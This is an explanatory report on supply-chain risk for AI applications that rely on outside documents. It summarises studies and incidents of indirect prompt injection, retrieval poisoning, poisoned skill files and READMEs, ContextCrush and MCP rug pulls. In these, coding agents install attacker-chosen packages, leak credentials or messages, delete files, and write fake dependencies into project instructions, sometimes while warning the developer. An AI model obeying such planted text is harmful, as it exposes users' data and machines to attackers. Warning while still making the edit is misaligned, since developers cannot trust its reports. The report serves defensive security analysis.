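# Supply-chain risk in AI applications that rely on outside documents and data

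## How an edit to an outside document changes what an AI system does

A large language model writes by predicting what comes next from the text so far. Its training ends at some date, so it needs outside text to answer questions about a shop's current returns policy or the newest version of a software library. Many applications fetch that text and give it to the model along with the question. The text usually belongs to someone else, such as a supplier that runs a web page, a vendor that maintains a manual, or a data company that publishes a feed. These owners can edit it at any time without telling the people who rely on it.

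A *source document* is any outside text or data record that an application reads while working. People and systems are *upstream* if they write, host or pass on the document before the application reads it. A *silent edit* changes a source document under the same name or address without notifying those who rely on it.

Manufacturers and software companies call this problem supply-chain risk. In *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a guest commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Melina Beykou compares a corrupted software package to a batch of bad bolts from a reputable warehouse, because every product that uses the bolts inherits the flaw. She adds that AI products depend on continuously updated integrations that the deployer does not control, and that buyers often assume trust they have never verified.

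A silent edit to a source document differs from a *silent update*, which *Silent Updates* (2026) defines as a change to a deployed AI system that materially affects what users see, without public disclosure. The paper lists retrieval components among the places where such a change can happen. Typically, the company that runs or supplies the system makes a silent update without outsiders knowing, whereas even the operator may not know about a silent edit to a source document.

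### What an answer depends on

The dependence fits on one line:

output at time *t* = *f*(model, prompt, code, request, documents read at time *t*)

Here, "prompt" means the operator's standing instructions to the model, and "request" means what the user asks. Many models generate text with some randomness, so the same inputs can produce somewhat different outputs.

In ordinary release control, a team keeps the code and the prompt under version control, specifies the model version, and runs a *test question set* (fixed questions or tasks with known correct results) before each release. The team makes a release only when it changes something itself, so edits to the outside documents, which may happen every day, don't trigger a test.

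Customers have less control over a model than it seems when another company hosts it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that a provider can change a model's weights, safety policies or serving infrastructure without changing its address. It cites an older measurement in which the share of GPT-4's generated code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, with no change of version. Still, customers can often request a dated version of a model, which few web pages offer.

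### A shop, a coding agent and a data feed

A hypothetical online shop has an assistant that answers customers' questions about goods from many suppliers. The assistant reads 2,000 outside pages and gives 10,000 answers a day, 200 of which depend on one page where a maker of kitchen appliances sets out its returns terms. If the return period on that page changes from 30 days to 14, 200 customers a day start to get a different answer, even though nobody at the shop has changed the model, the prompt or the code.

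The number of sources is a poor guide to exposure. The shop's returns page is one of its 2,000 sources, but 2% of answers draw on it. If every answer drew on one page and all pages were used equally, each page would support five answers a day. The returns page supports forty times that many.

The second system is a coding agent. An *agent* is an application in which a model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the result goes back into the model's input for the next choice. *You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop as observing, reasoning and acting. Suppose a developer asks such an agent to install a vendor's database software on a computer. The agent opens the vendor's installation guide and runs the commands in it. If the vendor changes the download address in the guide's fourth step, the agent downloads from the new address.

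The third is a data feed of parcel weights, which the shop's delivery assistant uses to quote postage. The feed contains only numbers, and the unit appears only on a documentation page. When the publisher switches from kilograms to pounds, a 10 kg parcel appears as 22. The assistant treats this as 22 kg and quotes postage for a parcel more than twice as heavy. A check for absurd values would not catch the error, because 22 kg is a believable parcel weight.

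### From the edited page to the customer's answer

*Retrieval* means finding passages relevant to a request and placing them in the model's input. An edit to the returns page must go through several stages of retrieval before any customer notices the change.

Before a model can read a web page, a program must fetch the page and turn it into plain text. Web pages mix their information with navigation, adverts and scripts, and Howard (2024), in *The /llms.txt file, v2*, calls converting them back into clean text difficult and imprecise. The result can differ from what a person sees on the screen. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) presents Office files crafted so that the extracted text includes words a human reader does not see, omits words the reader does see, or runs in a different order. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (2026) finds that models generally preserve the extracted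 text and do not reconcile it with the rest of the document. An employee who opens a document to check an answer may therefore see different text from what the model received.

Systems that search thousands of pages usually prepare them in advance and store the result in an *index*, which allows fast searching. Preparation includes cutting each page into passages. By default, OpenAI's *Vector Stores* uses passages of at most 800 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), with an overlap of 400 tokens between neighbours. Any stretch of up to 400 tokens therefore lies whole inside at least one passage. Statements further apart can end up in separate passages, such as the return period near the top of a page and an exception for opened goods near the bottom. Because the page is cut by length, adding a paragraph at the top shifts every later boundary and can separate two sentences that nobody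 edited.

A customer then asks whether she can return a mixer after three weeks, and the search ranks the passages by how well they match her question. OpenAI's *Retrieval* describes semantic search as a technique that finds text with a similar meaning even when it shares few or no keywords with the query. Typically, the software converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers and measures how close the lists are. In documentation for its earlier Assistants product, OpenAI describes running keyword and semantic searches together, reordering the results, and adding at most 20 passages to the model's input.

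If the shop's 2,000 pages average 2,000 tokens each, the default splitting yields about 8,000 passages, and the 20 retrieved are only 0.25 percent of them. Replacing "30" with "14" should barely change the returns passage's rank, because its subject stays the same, so the system retrieves the new figure where it used to retrieve the old one. A complete rewrite of the page could change its rank a lot.

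The application now combines the operator's instructions, the customer's question and the selected passages into one run of text, which becomes the model's input. The model finds "14 days" in it and tells the customer that three weeks is too late, though it answered yes to the same question the day before.

### Edits that work without being quoted

Ranking is a competition for a limited number of places, so a document can change an answer by pushing another document out.

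Suppose the shop's assistant passes only the five best passages to the model, and the supplier's returns passage comes fifth with a score of 0.71. The maker of a rival mixer then rewrites its warranty page and adds a paragraph about sending appliances back. The new paragraph scores 0.74, which pushes the returns passage into sixth place and out of the model's input, although the returns passage itself has not changed. The model answers from the five passages it now receives, perhaps using a general page on which the shop promises 60 days for its own-brand goods, and the warranty page does not appear in the answer.

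This is hard to investigate. An employee who follows up the complaint will open the page that the answer cites, find it unchanged, and may conclude that the model made the figure up. The evidence is in the list of candidate passages, which many applications do not keep. OpenAI's *File search* says that the tool's response includes references to files but leaves out the search results unless the developer asks for them. It also warns that a lower limit on the number of results saves tokens and time but may reduce answer quality. A lower limit also makes displacement easier, because the search returns fewer passages.

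When a site adds a few hundred pages on related subjects, the new pages compete with the passages already there in the same way, even if nobody intends it.

Editing a file whose purpose is to direct readers elsewhere can have a similar effect. An *llms.txt* file summarises a website's documentation for AI systems and links to the detailed pages. Howard proposed the format in 2024 and revised it in August 2026. He reports that by then thousands of sites had published one and coding agents routinely fetched documentation. Agents look in the file for what they need and follow the relevant links. If a vendor points the "installation" link at a different guide, the agent's commands change even though neither guide has been edited.

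### Tool descriptions, skill files and hidden instructions

Some source documents reach the model without going through the ranking of passages. Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) describes the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as an open protocol for connecting language-model applications with "external data sources and tools". An *MCP server* is a program that offers tools or documents to AI applications through MCP. Each tool comes with a *tool description*, which explains to the model what the tool does and when to use it. If an application places the full list of descriptions in the model's input, every request includes all of them. While an edit to the returns page affects questions about returns, rewording a tool description can affect any task in which the model might choose that tool or might now fail to.

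Model Context Protocol's draft text on tools allows the set of tools to change over time. It recommends, but does not require, that servers which support change notices send one when the list changes. Under the July 2026 release, clients have to opt in to each type of notice (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The draft refers to changes to "the list of available tools", so it is not entirely clear whether a server must count a reworded description of an existing tool as a change.

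A *skill file* is a packaged set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a kind of task. According to Agent Skills, the open format's website, the agent loads only each skill's name and description at startup, reads the full instructions when a task matches the description, and then follows them, running scripts or opening further files as needed. *Authoring Agent Skills* (Destefanis, 2026) describes a skill as "inert text until a model reads it" and notes that the match between task and description is probabilistic. A one-line edit to the description can therefore make a skill load for tasks that didn't trigger it before, or make it stop loading without any error message.

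NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many vulnerabilities in language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. In *indirect prompt injection*, the model follows an instruction that comes from a source document rather than from the user. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it.

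His title compares the attack to an older one on databases. There, a programmer can mark the user's text as data, and the database engine will never run it as a command. Text given to a language model can't be marked off this way, because the model only predicts the next token from everything before it. He thinks nobody may ever fully fix the vulnerability, and advises designers to limit what a system can do once an attack succeeds.

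How much an edit can do depends on which tools the application combines. A March 2026 post on tool annotations (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes a demonstration in which researchers put instructions into a calendar event. One server supplied the calendar and a separate tool could run code on the user's machine, so the text in the event led to code running there. Users routinely combine tools from several servers, and the post concludes that the risk belongs to the session as a whole.

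### Live reading and scheduled refreshes

With *live reading*, the application fetches a source document when it needs it, so every edit takes effect immediately. An index uses *snapshots*, which are stored copies of documents made at a known time, so an edit has no effect until the next refresh.

Operators do not always know whether their system is reading a live document or a stored copy. Google's *URL context* documents a tool that lets Gemini models read web addresses a developer supplies. The tool checks an internal index first and fetches the live page only if the index lacks it. Google Cloud's *URL context* warns that the index may be out of date, so a model given an address may not see the page's current text. A similar delay can occur with MCP, because since July 2026 responses that list tools have stated how long a client may keep its copy.

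If the shop's 200 answers are spread evenly over 24 hours and the index refreshes once a night, an edit made at a random hour takes an average of 12 hours to reach the index. In that time, an average of 100 customers still get the old figure of 30 days. If the supplier really has shortened the period, reading the document live would have prevented those wrong answers.

Now suppose the edit is a mistake that the supplier corrects after three hours. If the assistant reads the document live, 25 customers get the wrong figure. With the nightly refresh, there is a one-in-eight chance that the refresh falls within those three hours. If it does, the wrong figure stays until the following night and reaches 200 customers, so the average is again 25. The delay alone therefore does not reduce the average harm from a short-lived mistake. It helps only if a person or a program uses the time to compare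 the new text with the old before the assistant starts to use it.

Snapshots also keep a record of the text the application used. If an application reads pages live and saves nothing, its operator may be able to see only the current version of a page, not the version behind an earlier answer.

### Four causes of a wrong answer

The change from 30 to 14 could have come about in quite different ways, and the right response depends on which.

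The edit may be a correct update. For example, the supplier has shortened the period, and the assistant should use the new one as soon as it can. Correct updates still cause damage when something downstream depended on the old form. In the parcel weights example, the publisher was entitled to switch to pounds and may well have announced the change, but no program at the shop reads such notices.

The edit may be a mistake, for example if an employee of the supplier meant to change the terms for clearance goods but changed the general page instead. The shop's customers then hear that they have 14 days to return an appliance when they have 30, and some keep appliances they had the right to return.

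Text can go out of date without being edited. Suppose the supplier shortens the period in its contracts but forgets to update the web page, which still lists 30 days. An alarm that looks for changes won't go off, because the file is the same. Installation guides go out of date in the same way when a command that was safe for one version of a program fails or does harm on the next.

Finally, an attacker may have edited the document. NIST uses the term *resource control* for an attacker's ability to modify documents or web pages that a model will take in at run time. The attacker needs no access to the application. Kao and colleagues list plausible routes for software documentation: an attacker publishes and promotes a project with a poisoned guide, slips a change into a popular project's documentation past reviewers who look mainly at code, or alters a page several links away from the one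 the agent opens first. In their tests on a commercial agent, up to 85% of such attacks extracted private data. An attacker can also insert false information instead of an instruction, such as a wrong return period or bank account number. A filter that looks for commands will pass it because it reads like an ordinary fact.

Three of these causes, the correct update, the mistake and the attack, can leave the same two digits on the supplier's page, so inspecting the text cannot distinguish them. Telling them apart requires facts from outside the document: who made the edit, whether that person had the authority to make it, and whether the contract or a telephone call to the supplier confirms it. Some of these facts may be in the document's *provenance*, the record of who produced it, when, and what anyone has done to it since.

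### Why a lockfile does not cover prose

Software developers have long faced a form of this problem, because most programs use packages that other people write, and a package can change between installations. Developers use a *lockfile* to fix the exact version of every outside package. It normally also records each package's *hash*, a short value computed from a file's bytes that in practice changes whenever the file changes. An installer can recompute the hash and reject a package that does not match. Accepting only one named version of a source, ideally with a hash to identify it, is called *pinning*. *Test Before You Deploy* describes dependency changes in a traditional software supply chain as "versioned, tested, and explicitly adopted".

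Even if the coding agent's project has a flawless lockfile, that file won't list the web page where the agent learned how to install the database, because the agent fetched the page with a browser or search tool rather than the package installer. Kao and colleagues argue more generally that research on software supply chains has concentrated on build systems, dependency resolution and malicious code, and that existing frameworks leave out written instructions that an agent will carry out.

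Adding the page to the lockfile by hand would help little. Package registries keep old versions available under their numbers, whereas an edited web page usually replaces its predecessor, leaving nothing to pin unless the reader has saved a snapshot. A lockfile also depends on knowing the set of packages before the program runs, but nobody can list an agent's pages in advance because it chooses them during the task and follows links from one to the next. Hash checks need a trustworthy value to compare against. NIST recommends them for web-scale training data, where the provider publishes the hashes and the downloader verifies the files, but a kitchen-appliance maker does not publish a hash for its returns page.

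An edit to a document can even add a package to the project's lockfile. If an edited guide tells the agent to install an additional package, the agent installs it and the lockfile records its version and hash, so the project stays pinned to a package that nobody chose.

Pinning does protect some written text. Documentation that ships inside a package is covered by the package's hash, and a team that copies a skill folder into its own repository fixes the wording until someone there changes it. Neither measure covers a live page that the text sends the agent to. Pinning can also keep outdated text in use. If the shop had pinned the supplier's page when it listed 30 days, and the supplier had then really changed to 14, the assistant would have kept giving 200 wrong answers a day while the document's hash matched every time.

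## What altered documents have done in tests and incidents

### Wrong facts against what a model already knows

A supplier's mistaken edit may make a document contradict something a model learned correctly in training, which researchers call a *knowledge conflict*. Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou measured the effects of such conflicts in *ClashEval* (2024). They assembled more than 1,200 questions in six subject areas, including drug dosages and Olympic records, and altered the answer in the accompanying text, sometimes slightly and sometimes absurdly. The six models they tested, including GPT-4o, replaced their own correct answer with the wrong one in the text more than 60% of the time. The models followed the text less often when its answer was further from the truth, and more often when they had low confidence in their own answer.

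Both patterns increase the shop's risk. Fourteen days looks like an ordinary return period, and a model has probably never learned one appliance maker's terms, so the 60% figure is probably too low for local facts like these. The models of 2024 are several generations old, and newer ones may be better at spotting a false Olympic record, but they still have no independent knowledge of the supplier's terms.

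Making models less likely to accept what documents say would not solve this, because they would then also reject genuine updates. A recent correction and a forgotten file can conflict with a model's training in much the same way, so an abandoned installation guide can override newer and better knowledge from training.

### False documents in a searched collection

*PoisonedRAG* (2024), by Wei Zou, Runpeng Geng and colleagues, examined how much false text an attacker would need to plant. It is the best-known early attack on *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), the practice of giving a model retrieved passages along with a question. The researchers added five false texts per question to a collection of millions, and the model gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time.

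That attacker had to know the question in advance. Ye, Su and Qian (2025) dropped this requirement in *ImportSnare*. They studied assistants that write code using retrieved manuals, and tried to make them import a package chosen by the attacker, such as one whose name sounds like a safer edition of matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. Their attacker can add documents but cannot edit or delete existing ones, and so has less power than the owner of a source document.

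Each planted document was ordinary code documentation with two additions. One was a string of characters, found by automated search, that made the document more similar to likely questions, so it ranked higher. The other was a comment recommending the false package. Ye and colleagues used 80% of a set of programming questions to build these documents and kept the rest for testing. They counted an attack as successful only when the finished code imported the false package.

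The planted documents ranked highly. For matplotlib, they made up 0.15% of the collection but took an average of 7.4 of the ten places in the model's input. The success rate began to rise once they exceeded 3% of the documents about matplotlib, or 0.01% of the whole collection. A large collection therefore offers little protection, because a planted document competes mainly with others on the same subject.

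Given these passages, GPT-4o-mini imported the false matplotlib in 68% of answers, DeepSeek-v3 in 27%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 26%, GPT-4o in 10% and GPT-4-Turbo in 3%. According to the abstract, success rates exceed 50% for popular libraries such as matplotlib, but only one of the six models attacked exceeded 50% for matplotlib. Across all packages, the rates ranged from zero to 96%. The highest was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a Rust package, and no JavaScript package reached 17% on any of the six models.

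The false package's name also affected the results. Models mostly resisted misspelled names, which Ye and colleagues attribute to the models' ability to correct typing errors. They more often accepted a familiar name with an ending that suggested a safe or newer version. Even when the false name for seaborn, another charting library, began with "malware", DeepSeek-v3 imported the package in 53% of answers and GPT-4o in 47%. The seaborn rates are all multiples of one-fifteenth, so there were probably only 15 test questions, which would make these figures eight answers and seven.

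Knowledge from training gave some protection. When Ye and colleagues asked DeepSeek-v3, without any documents, to complete a line importing a machine-learning package, it chose scikit-learn in 100 of 100 trials. With planted documents in the collection, it imported a misspelt scikit-learn in 16% of answers. The two tests used different requests, so their results are not directly comparable, but the model's very strong preference for scikit-learn evidently did not always hold.

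For comparison, Ye and colleagues also tested documents that lacked the ranking string and had a single plain comment recommending the false package on security grounds. GPT-4o-mini still imported the false matplotlib in 19% of answers. A well-meaning author who recommends the wrong package, or a package that its maintainers have since abandoned, could presumably have a similar effect.

### The Context Hub test

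Coding agents act on their own answers, while assistants that only write answers leave the next step to a person. These agents often rely on guides written by strangers. Context Hub is an open-source tool that supplies such guides, and Andrew Ng introduced it as a possible "Stack Overflow for AI coding agents". Contributors submit guides through GitHub, maintainers accept them, and an MCP server delivers them to agents on request. Soon after its launch, Context Hub offered more than 1,000 documents.

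In March 2026 the developer Mickey Shmueli tested what one bad guide could do and published the results as LAP's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great*. He wrote one guide for Plaid Link, which connects applications to bank accounts, and one for Stripe Checkout, which takes payments. In each, he used a nonexistent package throughout the code examples and included instructions to install it and a request that the agent add it to CLAUDE.md, the file where a project keeps standing instructions for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Shmueli served the guides from a local disk through Context Hub's normal interface, so no harmful text reached the public registry.

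He tested three Claude models, from smallest to largest Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, at four effort settings. He ran each combination ten times with each of the two guides, for a total of 240 runs. He isolated the runs in a container and reset the project folder before each one. Afterwards a script searched the project's files for the exact name of the fake package.

| Result, out of 40 runs each | Haiku | Sonnet | Opus |
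|---|---|---|---|
| Plaid: fake package in dependency list or code | 40 | 21 | 0 |
| Plaid: fake package in CLAUDE.md | 35 | 23 | 0 |
| Plaid: warning to the developer | 0 | 19 | 30 |
| Stripe: fake package in dependency list or code | 40 | 14 | 0 |
| Stripe: fake package in CLAUDE.md | 36 | 23 | 15 |
| Stripe: warning to the developer | 0 | 19 | 9 |

Haiku added the package to the project in all 80 runs and never flagged it, while Opus added it in none of its 80. If the runs were independent, Opus's result is still compatible with a true rate of almost 4%, which would matter to a company that runs an agent thousands of times a week.

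Opus never added the fake package to the dependency list or the code, but in 15 of 40 Stripe runs it recorded the package in CLAUDE.md as a project dependency. Later sessions that read the file would treat this as the project's own rule.

A nonexistent package does no damage, because the installation fails. But an attacker could register the name. Installing a Python package can run its author's code with the developer's permissions, so an ordinary install command could then give the attacker control of the machine. Shmueli did not register the names or carry out this attack.

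A higher effort setting was not a reliable safeguard. On the Plaid guide, Opus warned in five of ten runs at the lowest setting and in all ten at the highest. On the Stripe guide, the fake package appeared in CLAUDE.md in one run at the lowest setting, six at the second highest and four at the highest. With only ten runs per setting, some of these differences may be due to chance.

#### Why a warning did not mean resistance

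A model's warning and its file edits are separate outputs, so it can write "this package looks suspicious" in its reply and still leave the package in the project. LAP reports that in some Sonnet sessions the model gave a warning and the dependency list still contained the fake package.

The published counts support this only in part. At every setting, Sonnet's warnings and its runs with the package in place add up to ten or fewer, so these counts alone don't show that it ever did both in the same run. The CLAUDE.md counts are more informative. At four of the eight combinations of guide and setting, each with ten runs, the warnings and the altered instruction files add up to 11. So in at least four runs, Sonnet must have warned the developer and also written the package into the project's standing instructions.

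A developer who reads the reply can delete the line, but a build system will install everything on the dependency list regardless of the reply, and a colleague who copies the project a month later won't have read it.

#### How far the result carries

Shmueli develops LAP, an open-source alternative to Context Hub that uses official specifications and no community text. He discloses this, and it matters less because the script only looks for an exact name and he has released the session records.

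A bigger doubt is that the agent might have obeyed less often with different prompts. Its standing instructions told it always to use Context Hub before writing code and to follow the setup steps in the documentation, and the Stripe request also told it to follow the docs. None of the 240 runs tested an agent without these instructions. The Plaid and Stripe guides also differed in structure, so the difference in their results does not establish that models are less careful with well-known services. The published results name only the model tiers, not the versions, and Anthropic has released newer models since.

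The runs also begin with the guide already accepted, whereas an attacker would first have to persuade a maintainer to accept it. Shmueli did not attempt this, but he looked at the project's public record between 20 and 23 March. Maintainers were merging documentation within hours, and some core members merged their own contributions almost immediately. Three security contributions had received no review, including one that would have verified the integrity of the content. A contributor could label a guide "official" without proving it. The team had not publicly acknowledged a detailed vulnerability report filed on 12 March. This suggests hurried reviewing, but it does not prove that a maintainer would have accepted a payment guide with an unknown package in its first command.

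### ContextCrush

Context7, a competing documentation service run by Upstash, let maintainers of a software library add "Custom Rules" to the library's entry to help AI assistants interpret the documentation. Its server has more than eight million npm downloads, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*. Context7 passed the rules to agents unchanged, with no such reviewer checking them.

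Researchers at Noma Labs, part of the security company Noma Security, showed that anyone with a GitHub account could register a library, put instructions in its rules and wait for a developer's assistant to look it up. In their demonstration, the assistant collected files containing passwords and access keys, sent the contents to a repository the attacker controlled, and deleted local files under the pretext of a clean-up. The researchers also warned that an attacker can inflate popularity rankings and trust scores, which may falsely reassure a developer who checks them before choosing a library.

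Noma reported the ContextCrush flaw on 18 February 2026. Upstash began work the next day and on 23 February released a fix that filters the rules. ContextCrush worked in a demonstration against a real product, but Infosecurity Magazine found no evidence that attackers had exploited it.

The US National Vulnerability Database published its entry on the flaw, *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026), on 18 August, almost six months after the fix. A company that waits for such entries before acting would not have known about the flaw until then. VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions* credits a Noma researcher and rates the flaw 6.4, or medium. The codes behind that score record no damage to Context7 and potentially high damage to the systems connected to it.

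### Harmful steps inside example code

The Custom Rules attack gave the agent direct orders. In *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026) instead hid the harmful step in a code example or configuration template inside a skill file. They reasoned that an agent would treat examples in documentation as the right way to do the job, copy them into its own work and run the result. This attack could change files and settings on the user's machine, whereas PoisonedRAG corrupted only what a model wrote.

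Security experts wrote 81 harmful skills by hand, and Claude Opus 4.6 turned these into a set of 1,070. The set covers 15 kinds of attack, from stealing credentials to redirecting package downloads, and almost half the skills are meant to tamper with the software supply chain. Qu and colleagues gave every skill to eight combinations of agent program and model, each time with a routine request to process a file. They recorded whether the agent refused, wrote the harmful code or settings without running them, or ran them.

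The last column of the table below excludes runs that crashed or timed out, which the published percentages count as failed attacks.

| Agent program and model | Ran it | Wrote or ran it | Failed runs | Wrote or ran it, completed runs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 2.3% | 13.5% | 0.7% | 13.5% |
| Claude Code, GLM-4.7 | 2.4% | 16.8% | 1.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Code, MiniMax-M2.5 | 13.3% | 20.5% | 1.5% | 20.8% |
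| OpenHands, Sonnet 4.6 | 10.7% | 22.0% | 12.6% | 25.1% |
| OpenHands, GLM-4.7 | 27.1% | 33.5% | 10.1% | 37.3% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 25.5% | 27.0% | 64.5% | 76.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 3.8% | 11.6% | 61.0% | 29.7% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.2% | 14.0% | 6.5% | 15.0% |

The abstract gives a range of 11.6% to 33.5%. The lower figure comes from Codex, where 61% of runs failed for technical reasons. Among the runs that finished, the figure is close to 30%. This correction is rough because the harmful skills may have been more or less likely than others to cause a crash, but it does mean that the table isn't good evidence that Codex is the safest choice.

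For comparison, Qu and colleagues tested 1,070 plainly worded orders on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, and the agent executed none. It executed 25 of the hidden versions. The increase is small in absolute terms, but it shows that the agent's resistance to plainly worded orders did not fully extend to hidden ones.

Short files that requested routine-looking changes worked best. Of the 25 skills that Sonnet executed in Claude Code, 18 tampered with package sources or other configuration. One 479-byte skill succeeded with all three models in Claude Code. It added an outside package source to the settings of Python's installer, and the models treated this as ordinary setup work. Such a change outlasts the session because every later installation checks the new source.

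Qu and colleagues argue that the protections in the surrounding program are nearly redundant for a well-trained model, but their numbers do not quite support this. Their evidence is that only five skills that Sonnet had refused in Claude Code ran in OpenHands, which has no such protections of its own, compared with 219 for GLM-4.7. However, Sonnet's executions also rose from 25 in Claude Code to 115 in OpenHands. By subtraction, at least 78 of those 115 must have been skills for which Sonnet had already written the harmful code in Claude Code but not run it. Claude Code may well have stopped that code from running, though the two programs differ in too many ways for this comparison to settle the matter.

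An automatic scanner caught 90.7% of the skills. Of the 99 it missed, 27 (2.5% of the set) also got past the models' own safeguards. The three models in Claude Code often disagreed, and only 17 skills got past all of them.

The study assumes that the agent has already loaded the harmful skill. In practice, an attacker must first get the skill chosen from a marketplace such as SkillsMP, which lists more than 631,000 skills and requires no security review. Another Claude model graded most of the results, and two experts checked a tenth of them. Vendors nonetheless confirmed four security problems across the four agent programs and fixed two. After OpenHands added a warning to its standing instructions that repository content is untrusted, the agent refused all three attacks that had previously worked.

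### Altered installation guides

Users choose to install skills, but agents routinely read the README, the introductory file in most software projects that explains how to set the program up. Kao and colleagues took 500 READMEs from real projects in five programming languages and inserted an instruction to send a private file to an outside server, sometimes followed by an instruction to delete the traces. Annotators checked that each insertion was plausible for its project.

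The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the private data reached the server, a stricter test than looking for the command in the agent's output. The success rate of up to 85% was for a version of Claude that operates a whole computer, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, an early 2025 model that Anthropic has long since replaced.

Instructions worded as direct commands worked best, while the agent tended to skip suggestions because it treated them as optional. The requested action mattered more than the wording. With the instruction in the README itself, the agent uploaded the file in six of seven trials but emailed it in only one of seven. Kao and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to treat email as risky but had not learned the same about file transfers.

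The attack was slightly more effective when the instruction was on a page linked from the README than when it was in the README itself. With one link in between, uploads succeeded in all seven trials. That was only one more than with no link, but a larger experiment found a difference in the same direction. With four links, uploads succeeded in three of seven trials. An operator who checks only the README would miss an instruction on a linked page.

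Tests on other models give weaker evidence. In a simulation with four models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, between 46% and 79% of runs ended with the model calling a function that would have leaked data, but no real file left a computer. In a separate agent called OpenDevin, the model failed by finding the right file and writing the right command, but the sandbox prevented a leak by blocking outgoing traffic.

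#### Whether people and filters notice

Kao and colleagues gave 15 people from a European university three altered READMEs each and asked them to suggest improvements to clarity and completeness. Nobody identified an inserted instruction as suspicious. Readers did not comment on the instruction in 53% of the 45 reviews, objected only to its grammar or style in 40%, and expressed vague unease in a few. The researchers deliberately did not mention security, so the result reflects how people normally review documentation. Reviewers told to look for attacks might do better.

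Rule-based filters were of little use. The three that caught most of the altered files also flagged between 70% and 90% of the harmless ones, because a normal installation guide is full of commands and addresses. Language models did better than the paper's summary suggests. Given a one-line request to judge whether the file was safe, GPT-4o flagged 90% of the altered READMEs and none of the harmless ones. When the instruction was behind a link, it flagged only 30%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate dropped from 80% to 10%. All the rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests that each is based on a small number of files. Still, the drop has an obvious explanation, since a filter that receives only the README cannot check the linked page.

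### Tests of a change over time

The headline numbers from these experiments don't show which kind of attack each one tested. An attacker can add a new document, alter one that people already trust, or change a tool description after a user has approved the tool. Ye and colleagues added documents to a collection. The skill-file study, the Context Hub test and the ContextCrush demonstration also gave the agent something new. The README study comes closest to tampering with a trusted source, because it altered copies of real projects' files, but the agent had never worked with the clean versions. ClashEval also changed existing text and showed each model only the altered version.

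Some applications ask the user to approve a tool when installing it. If the server's owner later rewrites the tool's description and the application does not ask again, the new description takes effect without the user's approval. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* calls this a *rug pull*.

In *WhatsApp MCP Exploited*, published on 7 April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack that used an altered tool description. A user had connected an agent to a trustworthy server for WhatsApp messages and to an unrelated server that the attacker controlled. The attacker's server first offered a harmless tool, then switched to a malicious description once the user had approved the tool. The agent then leaked the user's message history. The attack required no flaw in the trustworthy server, and WhatsApp's encryption did not prevent it because the agent had legitimate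 access to the messages in readable form.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) include the rug pull among 31 attacks on MCP in *MCPXKIT*. They point out that it gets past a code review before installation because the tool contains nothing harmful then. The demonstration shows that the sequence works, but it does not provide a success rate that can be compared with those for READMEs or skill files.

Tests of this kind are rare. Chu (2026) examined 116 papers published up to April 2026 for *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* and found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions. This evidence is indirect, because Chu's category concerns what an agent stores in its own memory, and an edit to an outside page need not involve any memory. Chu also classified the papers without a second reader to check the categories.

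Without such tests, it is hard to apply the percentages to a silent edit. An agent that has installed the same database from the same guide fifty times may have notes or settings from the clean version, which could make it less likely to follow a changed step. But its operator may have stopped reading the output after the first ten successes. A test that shows the agent one bad document once doesn't measure either effect.

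Public incidents add little evidence. PolicyLayer, a company that sells security controls for MCP, looked for a named victim of a rug pull in live use and had found none by April 2026. In a similar case, Koi Security reported in September 2025 that postmark-mcp, an MCP server for sending email, had some fifteen clean versions before version 1.0.16 added code that secretly copied users' emails to an outside address. Users who updated from an earlier version received the harmful one under a name they already trusted. However, the attacker changed the program's code, not a tool's description. The lack of named victims of a changed description is weak reassurance, because an attacker can restore the old text after the theft.

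## Listing the sources and what each one is trusted for

A team listing its application's sources from memory would probably name the ones in its settings files, such as supplier pages, MCP servers and feeds. The list would leave out pages that an agent reached by following links and packages that it installed because a guide mentioned them.

Even an agent's own tools can be missing from every list. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes research by Glow Labs, which read transcripts of real coding sessions, selecting those in which an agent had installed or suggested a deprecated MCP server, one that its maintainers no longer want people to use. In 98% of the selected sessions, the agent appears to have supplied the package name from its training data, and in the rest the user had asked for the old package by name. The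 names were in the transcripts, but no dependency file listed the servers because the agents started them through npx, a command that downloads and runs a JavaScript package in one step. The company's software inventory did not register a new application either, and security monitoring recorded only a trusted program fetching a public package.

### Building the list from logs

A dependable list starts from what the system fetched, and no single log records all of it. An agent's transcript records each tool call, including the address of every page the agent opened, and the task it was working on. If the agent runs an installation script, the transcript may show only the command and not the files the script downloaded. A log of outgoing network connections records those downloads, but on encrypted connections it usually shows only the domain, not the page. It also omits pages that a model's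 provider fetches on its own servers, as Google does for Gemini's URL tool. An application that answers from an index fetches nothing when the customer asks a question, so the useful record is the list of passages that went into each answer.

The team merges these logs into one entry per document, filed under the final address after any redirects, and counts how many answers or tasks each document went into. It then compares the result with the settings files. Nobody chose the addresses that appear only in the logs. Those that appear only in the settings are mostly candidates for removal, but MCP servers need another check because their tool descriptions may go into the model's input with every request, even if no agent has ever called the tools.

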